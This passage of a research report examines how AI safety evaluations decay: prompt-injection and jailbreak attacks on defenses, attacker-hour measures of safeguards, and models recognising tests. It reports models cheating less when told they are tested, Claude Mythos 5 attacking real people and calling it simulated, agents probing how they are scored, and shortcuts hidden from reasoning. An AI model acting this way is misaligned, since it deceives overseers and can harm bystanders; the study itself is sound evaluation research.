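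Even if the twelve language-model defenses had been a random sample, the failure of all twelve would be compatible with up to 22% of all defenses holding up. Above that share, the chance of drawing twelve failures in a row would fall below about 5% (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05).

### Old attacks on a new Gemini

Google's experience shows that a fixed set of attacks can quickly become uninformative, even without being published. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks from the same kinds of program, the old prompts succeeded against it only 18% of the time.

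New attacks succeeded much more often. Shi and colleagues ran TAP, one of the programs that had broken GPT-4 in the HarmBench tests, directly against Gemini 2.5. In a test where the attacker tries to steal a passport number through the user's email, TAP succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. In a calendar version of the test, it succeeded 94.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 and 100% on Gemini 2.0.

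If the new attacks serve as the fresh form, the old set's retained signal was about 0.92 (92 / 100) on Gemini 2.0 and between 0.19 (18 / 94.6) and 0.34 (18 / 53.6) on Gemini 2.5. The comparison is crude because the old prompts covered more kinds of tool and private data, and the new figures are for the best attack TAP found. Still, the old set lost most of its value in one model generation because of Google's training, not because outsiders had read the attacks.

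Some of the improvement was real. A different attack program succeeded 75% to 99% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 4% or less on Gemini 2.5. Across three programs and both versions of the test, the average success rate fell by roughly half, from about 89% to 42%. An evaluator with only the old prompts would have measured an 80% drop.

However, an attack tailored to a defense isn't always stronger than one developed for the undefended model. Shi and colleagues tried three attack programs against eight defenses for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attacks did at least as well as the non-adaptive ones. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defense gave the program misleading feedback without making the model much safer. A careful test therefore includes both kinds of attack.

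### One attempt or several

Adaptive attacks have an advantage partly because the attacker gets more tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the combined effect of extra tries and learning from them. It used 21 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model do something it shouldn't, such as reveal a secret or approve something it should reject. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.

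| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would have found more failures.

Extra tries alone could produce much of this increase, since a 1% chance of success per try becomes 14% over 15 independent tries. To test whether learning also mattered, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see them won 13 of 36.

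Bayoumi and colleagues tested several defenses on two small open models, giving an attacking model ten attempts at requests from HarmBench. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B with no defense, fixed prompts succeeded on 33, an attacker that saw the model's replies on 72, and an attacker that knew only that its attempts had failed on 70. With the strongest defense, the figures were 11, 48 and 41. Most of the increase over fixed prompts therefore came from trying again rather than from reading the replies.

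The two findings may be compatible. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers without history couldn't see their earlier attempts, so they may have repeated similar ones. The attacker in the other study knew that it had failed and should try something else. Small models are also easier to break, so the attacker has less to learn.

The number of attempts can change which defense looks better. On Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompts succeeded 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0% against a simple reminder to follow safety rules. Over ten attempts, the rates were 31.3% and 16.3%. Someone relying on the fixed test would have had no reason to avoid Spotlighting, which was about twice as easy to defeat over ten attempts.

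Collecting successful attacks can help keep a fixed test current, but mostly for the model they came from. When Jain and colleagues replayed the winning attacks from 62 contests, the attacks worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two models. Bayoumi and colleagues likewise found that only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model also beat Llama with the same defense.

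### Defenses that have held

The defenses that have done best do not rely on the model to recognize an attack. CaMeL and similar systems work this way, but they suit a limited range of tasks because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked replies before the user saw them, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That code had to look for particular secrets, and a rule for recognizing harmful advice would be much harder to write.

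Shi and colleagues at Google followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the warning cut the TAP attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate on Gemini 2.0 with the warning was 10.8%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning is too closely fitted to this simple test. The warning could also stop a user from sharing private information on purpose.

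Some of the twelve defenses have done better in later tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on several defenses, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, compared with 71% to 96% in the 2025 test. The lower rates don't necessarily mean the defenses improved, because the new study used different models and attackers. Adaptive success rates depend on the attacker as well as the defense, and defenses described as "tested against adaptive attacks" may have faced very different tests.

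Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the detector DataSentinel to catch attacks designed to evade it, and reported that it caught them. A few months later, Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried.

Researchers who publish defenses have seldom replied in print with new evidence that their method still works. The 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) still reports a 1.9% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo. It includes tests with one established adaptive attack program and describes the method as an initial step, not a solution to prompt injection.

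### Better attackers

A defense can also weaken because attackers improve, even if nobody publishes anything about it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by changing only the attacking model. The attackers tried to make an agent take a harmless action that its user hadn't asked for, with Google's protections outside the model switched off. Within 150 queries, attackers running Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24% of scenarios, while attackers running the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 66%.

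Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest target. The three weaker Gemini attackers never succeeded against it within 150 queries, so it would have received a perfect score in a report that used only those attackers. Another copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, and in 34% with the full budget of 320.

This is closer to true decay than most of the failures from 2018 to 2025. The defended model stays the same, and its original result may have been accurate for the attackers of the time, but the result becomes less informative as attackers improve. How fast this happens depends on general progress in AI rather than the date of publication.

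Published attack programs also become less effective over time. According to Kurakin and colleagues, static prompt-injection tests had stopped finding failures in leading models by mid-2025. An adaptive program that Meta released in 2025 succeeded in only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios when they ran it against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections on. Their own program succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. With those protections off, in the new scenarios, attackers running Gemini 4 Argon beat the same model 97% of the time within 150 queries. Meta's program was the only public one they could rerun, because most researchers keep their attack code or attacking models private to prevent misuse. Without access to these, it is hard to repeat the same adaptive test a year later and measure how much a defense has weakened.

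## Deployed safeguards measured in attacker hours

How long a safeguard stays unbroken depends partly on when someone tries to break it, so the hours attackers spend before breaking it are a better measure of its strength. If attackers break one safeguard after 10 hours of attempts and another after 3,000, the second was much harder to break, even if both were broken six months after release.

Attacker hours are easiest to count for the safeguards on commercial models, because AI companies and governments have skilled people attack these safeguards and keep some record of the time.

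### What counts as a break

Testers usually time the search for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines this as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right, so a single harmful answer would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would in effect remove the safeguards. OpenAI similarly argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress.

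Attacker hours from different tests aren't directly comparable because testers define a successful attack differently. Some require answers about as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, while others accept half the detail.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

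Safeguards differed just as much between models of similar age. Of two recent models from different developers, one took 30 minutes to break and the other five hours. On a single model, getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

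The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how either model's safeguards decayed over time. The first model's result does suggest how fast decay could be. The expert broke that model with a publicly known weakness, and the 10 minutes covers looking up and applying the weakness, not the original work of discovering it. If the second model's jailbreak became public and nobody fixed it, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

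In its GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that the Institute had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. In its GPT-5.6 system card in July, it reported that the Institute had found such jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology and an unnamed model, so these figures don't show that safeguards have stopped improving since then.

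### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic protects its Claude models with constitutional classifiers, which filter prompts and replies. It trains them largely on synthetic examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The paper reports that 183 people took an active part over two months and none succeeded. One apparent success came from an error in how the system was deployed.

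The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. With an improved version, Claude's refusal rate on users' conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than without the classifiers. This difference, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

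In February 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

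The prototype and the challenge version may have been equally strong, though the questions and rules also differed. The prototype looks about ten times as strong in calendar time, since it held for two months and the challenge version fell within a week, but the difference looks much smaller in attacker hours. Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate of the time spent on the prototype's bounty is 4,720 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, there would be about a 28% chance of finding none in that time.

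The estimate of hours is also rough. Sharma and colleagues based it on usage logs calibrated with participants' own reports, and its 90% range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe further attacks on the earlier type of classifier and on three newer designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A universal jailbreak has to do this for all eight.

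| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute, and then sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it.

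The newer system is probably stronger than the earlier classifiers, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. At the earlier classifiers' rates, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks. If breaks are independent, those rates would still give about a 12% chance of at most one high-risk vulnerability and a 32% chance of no universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is also compatible with a true rate as high as one every 580 hours.

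The time to each break is even less informative. The final system's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

The four universal jailbreaks against the earlier classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, but that average excludes the time spent by people who failed. If one person succeeds after 27 hours and nine others give up after 27 hours each, the group has spent 270 hours on one jailbreak. A company worried about one determined expert might care more about the 27-hour figure, but the 270-hour figure better reflects how rare success is.

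The final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. Some of those requests may have deserved refusal, so the share of wrong refusals could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025, but the new design accounts for little of that drop, because they report 0.073% for the earlier type of classifier.

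### Frozen and maintained safeguards

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that participants had a fixed target. Published academic defenses usually don't change either, so an attack that works on one today will still work next year, and the hours needed to break it will tend to fall as attackers learn. Models with downloadable weights have the same problem because, as the AI Security Institute notes, their developers no longer host them and so can't patch weaknesses. The institute's experts broke one such model in only 20 minutes.

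The developer of a hosted model can watch for accounts that keep triggering its filters, ban them, and update the filters when someone finds a jailbreak. In May 2025, Anthropic moved participants from one bounty to a new one for Claude Opus 4 and invited reports of universal jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2025). Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

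A robustness figure for a maintained safeguard therefore applies to one version on one date. The Institute's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 describes a version that OpenAI later updated several times. A configuration problem in the copy it received kept the Institute from checking whether the final version was better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally released.

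Blocking a known jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the next one harder to find. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the Institute reported in GPT-5.6, but the Institute kept finding new ones and expects more testing would find others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card includes a fixed set of prompts developed to break earlier GPT models. If the cyber tests resemble that set, the gap probably exaggerates the improvement, as Google's old attacks on Gemini did.

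How well a maintained safeguard works depends on both how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly the company fixes them. Suppose attackers take 30 days after each fix to find a new universal jailbreak, and the company takes three days to discover and fix it. A working jailbreak then exists 3/33, or 9%, of the time. If attackers need only six days, the share rises to 3/9, or 33%.

### What the hours leave out

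Davies calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that the time depends on who is attacking and what they can see. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. When its experts tested GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that screened replies, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and watch the filters' decisions in real time. In Anthropic's challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions.

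Experts also improve between tests. OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques over several launches. A jailbreak that takes six hours may depend on years of earlier work not included in that time. If experts need six hours for each new model, the safeguards may be improving about as fast as the experts are.

Attacker hours also measure only the time it takes to discover a jailbreak. Someone who copies a working one from a forum needs none of the original skill, so the hours overstate the protection against everyone but the first attacker, unless the company learns of the weakness and fixes it before the jailbreak spreads.

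AI assistance lets attackers do more in each hour. No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The bounty hours may also include some automation, since the final system received about one attempt every 32 seconds, which is fast for someone writing each prompt by hand.

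Attacker effort can also be measured in money, which can cover both labor and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The Institute's success against GPT-5.6 Sol within hours may not contradict this result, because the Institute had inside access and OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks it reported before launch. Dollar estimates go out of date just as hour estimates do, since $14,000 will buy a more capable automated attacker next year.

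A developer could correct for attackers' improvement by keeping an old version of its safeguards unchanged and having similar teams attack both it and each new version. If the old version took seven hours to break in 2025 and takes two in 2026, attackers have become 3.5 times as productive against it, through better tools, published knowledge or both. A new version that takes seven hours in 2026 would then have taken about 24 hours in 2025. This assumes that attackers' progress helps equally against both versions, which is doubtful if much of it comes from jailbreaks published for the old one.

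## Behavior tests that models recognize or are trained against

Behavior tests measure what a model does when nobody is attacking it, whereas jailbreak tests measure how hard people must work to make it misbehave. A behavior test might check whether an AI agent cheats on a task or deceives its user. These tests usually have no answer key to leak, but their results can still be misleading if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

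Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real use. If it recognizes a behavior test 20% of the time, the test will show a misbehavior rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. If a newer model has the same two rates but recognizes the test 80% of the time, the result will be 3.6%. The measured rate would fall by more than half, even though the newer model is no safer in real use.

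A new version of the test wouldn't reveal the problem if its scenarios were just as easy to recognize as tests, because the model would misbehave in 3.6% of them too. To find the error, researchers have to change whether the model suspects a test while keeping everything else the same.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure comes from one test and doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the Institute's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

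Anthropic's own measure is stricter. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge model scores how strongly that activity suggests test awareness. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

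Counting how often a model mentions a test is easier but less reliable, because the count can rise for trivial reasons. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the rate at 1% to 3% for earlier Claude models and 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

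Models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tried the probe on real user messages and questions from MASK, a test of honesty. Given one of each, the probe distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time at the layer of each model where it worked best.

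Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK questions gave no sign of test awareness. The probe also did little or no better than a random direction in the model's activity at predicting which replies would mention a test. The models may have recognized tests without saying so, or the probe may have picked up some other difference between benchmark questions and ordinary messages.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

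The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, which is a task with a tempting way to cheat. One line added to the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 0.93 |
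| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 0.21 |

Fable 5.2 cheated only about a fifth as much in the version labeled as a test as in the version without the label. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The label may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well, although it had little effect on Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of honeypots that peralice was developing, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But it exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the low honeypot score greatly overstates the improvement.

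Another method is to suppress the internal activity that goes with recognizing a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes Anthropic's experiment with this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic looked for internal features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, and many related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception. Suppressing a feature may have side effects, so the model's failure to recognize the test may not explain all of the change.

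Research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, cited in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Heidari and colleagues describe the overall evidence on behavior as mixed. One reason may be that the effect depends on the purpose the model's reasoning gives for the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, the researchers inserted such statements into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the eleven insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. An average over both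 kinds of awareness could therefore show no effect even if each had a large one.

Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of the Institute's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its claim that the situation was simulated may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than a cause of them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation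 is simulated.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being in a test. Only better training would be likely to carry over to real use.

Apollo Research has already abandoned one such test, because early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much test awareness that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals to run suppression experiments themselves.

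### What gives a test away

If a model recognizes a test because it has read about it, then publication made the test less valid. But a model may also recognize a test because it looked artificial from the start, or because the model is more capable and notices clues that older models missed.

Many tests look artificial. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a probe of Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. *Intent Laundering* found a similar weakness, conspicuous wording, in public sets of harmful requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Heidari and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognition depends largely on the benchmark's format.

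Better test design can remove some of these clues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gave open models scenarios in which an AI agent could act against its users' interests. Most of the models almost never mentioned a test. Implausible tasks made models aware of the test more than unrealistic settings did. Deleting prompt instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

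Training also affects how often a model shows signs of recognizing a test. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 32B saved at successive stages of training. Any sign of test awareness appeared in 0.9% of replies to MASK from the base model, 3.4% from the version trained on example conversations, and 6.1% from the final reasoning version. All the versions answered the same questions and shared the same early training, so published tests in the early training data can't explain the increase by themselves. However, most of the signs were weak or ambiguous, and the final version writes out its reasoning, which gives it more chances to mention a test.

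Studies disagree about whether larger models recognize tests more often. Heidari and colleagues cite a study that found they do, but the study of 37 models attributed recognition to instruction training rather than size.

In one case, publication clearly helped a model recognize a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which models search the web for obscure facts. In some runs, Claude recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Claude had web access during the test, so unlike the leaked GSM8K problems, these answers did not have to be in the training data. Finding the answers makes a model look more capable than it is, while recognizing a published honeypot might make it look safer.

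There is less evidence that published behavior tests enter training data and change results. In the most relevant experiment, a 2026 study cited by Heidari and colleagues, researchers trained a model on documents about how evaluations are designed. The model's safety scores rose, although it never mentioned being tested. This shows that training on descriptions of tests can be enough to change a model's results, and researchers publish many such descriptions. The study doesn't show how much the descriptions already on the web have affected commercial models.

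An experiment could separate these causes by giving published scenarios and equally artificial unpublished ones to two models, one trained before publication and one after. Suppose they suspected a test at these rates:

| Model | Published scenarios | Unpublished scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Older, trained before publication | 12% | 10% |
| Newer, trained after publication | 45% | 30% |

The older model's 10% shows how often a model of its ability recognizes the unpublished scenarios as tests. The newer model's 30% on the same scenarios suggests that greater ability or different training added 20 points. The newer model's gap between published and unpublished scenarios is 15 points. Two of those points were there before publication, so publication may have caused the other 13. The true effect could be larger, because a model that has read about test design may also recognize scenarios it has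 never seen. It could be smaller if the published scenarios contain clues that only the newer model can notice.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A behavior test can also lose validity when developers train a model against what the test measures. Tests commonly examine the model's written reasoning, where models often mention that they are about to take a shortcut. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that in one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the reasoning as well.

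Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and each measures something different:

- The frequency of words related to shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the model's solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

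The 61% is therefore a drop in suspicious words, not in shortcuts. If the features in the second figure track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start, so the behavior got worse while a count of suspicious words would have shown a great improvement. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

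How much validity the reasoning lost depends on what a reader looks for in it. The number of suspicious words per shortcut fell from 1.26 to 0.39, about 31% of its original level. The share of shortcuts mentioned at all fell less, from 88.8% to 63.6%, or 72% of its original level.

The run was small and was not part of training any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This loss occurred within a single training run and did not require publication.

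Developers could make the same mistake with test awareness by penalizing models for mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show why this might not help. They studied models deliberately trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65 points. Because both models were trained to behave this way, the gaps don't show how common such hidden differences are in ordinary models.

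A model may also adapt its behavior to an evaluation without further training if it can find out what the evaluation rewards. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had sought information about how an evaluation scored them.

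## How to estimate an evaluation's half-life

Estimating a half-life takes at least two measurements of retained signal and an assumption about what happened between them. The simplest assumption is that retained signal falls by the same proportion every month:

r(t) = r(0) × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

Here r(t) is the retained signal *t* months after release, r(0) is its value at release, and *h* is the half-life in months. Solving for *h* gives

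h = 0.693 × t / ln[r(0) / r(t)]

### A worked example

Suppose a developer writes 400 items for a refusal test, splits them at random, publishes 200 and keeps the other 200 private. Models at the time fail both halves equally often, so r(0) = 1. Twelve months later, a new model fails 12 of the public items (6%) and 30 of the private ones (15%). The retained signal is the public failure rate divided by the private one, 6/15 or 0.4, so the half-life is 0.693 × 12 / 0.916, or about 9 months.

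This estimate depends on only 42 failures. The standard error of ln r is about

√[(1 − 0.06)/12 + (1 − 0.15)/30] = 0.33

which gives a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.76 for r, and roughly 5 to 30 months for the half-life. The range extends much further upward because a retained signal close to 1 implies almost no decay.

More items would narrow it, if the failure rates stayed the same:

| Public items | Fresh items | 95% range for the half-life |
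|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 5 to 30 months |
| 200 | 1,000 | 6 to 24 months |
| 1,000 | 200 | 6 to 16 months |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 to 13 months |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 8 to 11 months |

Adding public items improves precision more than adding fresh ones because the model fails fewer public items. The extra items may already exist, since many public tests have more than 200. Precision depends on the number of failures, so strong models need larger tests. If the model failed 0.6% of the public items and 1.5% of the fresh ones, the author would need about ten times as many items for the same precision.

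These ranges account only for chance differences in which items each form contains. Models also differ in how much they have memorized, as the leak of HumanEval into ERNIE showed, so estimating a half-life for the test in general requires results from several models.

### The value at release

If r(0) had been 0.8 because the sealed items were a little harder, the half-life would be 12 months instead of 9. If r(0) had been 0.5, it would be 37 months. The author therefore has to run both forms at release, on models that can't have trained on either. This measurement has its own error, which widens the range from 5–30 months to about 5–40 if the release models fail 30% of the items on each form.

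The gap at release can be large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark items and on paraphrases. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, uncontaminated base models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, as large a drop as for deliberately contaminated models. Someone who assumed r(0) = 1 would have mistaken this gap for severe decay.

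Paraphrases are also a poor fresh form because a leak raises scores on them too. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would reveal only 6 of the 25 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% range of 50% to 113%.

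Suppose a model would fail 40% of a test without a leak. With gains of this size, it would fail 15% of the leaked items and 21% of the paraphrases. The true retained signal is 15/40, or 0.38, but using the paraphrases as the baseline would give 15/21, or 0.71. If the leak happened within a year of release, the estimated half-life would be 25 months, but the real one would be about 8. A fresh form therefore needs new problems rather than rewordings of the old ones.

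An author who has already published every item can't randomly split them into public and private sets. *CleanScore* suggests a partial substitute, a control bank of items written in two versions, both kept private. If a model does 8 points better on public items than on rewritten versions of them, and 3 points better on the first version of the control items than on the second, then exposure accounts for about 5 points, provided that rewriting had the same effect on both sets of items. Opoku and Banahene allow for a difference in that effect by widening the range by a stated amount, ρ, and showing how the conclusion changes as ρ grows.

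### Three groups of models

McLean and Pontiff separated luck from the effect of publication by comparing stock returns in three periods. An AI evaluator can similarly compare three groups of models: those the author used to select items, other models trained before the evaluation's release, and models trained after it.

Suppose an author keeps only the test items that several current models tend to miss, then has the same writers produce a new version of the test without filtering items this way.

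| Models | Fail public items | Fail fresh items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to select the items | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| Others trained before release | 45% | 36% | 1.25 |
| Trained after release | 15% | 20% | 0.75 |

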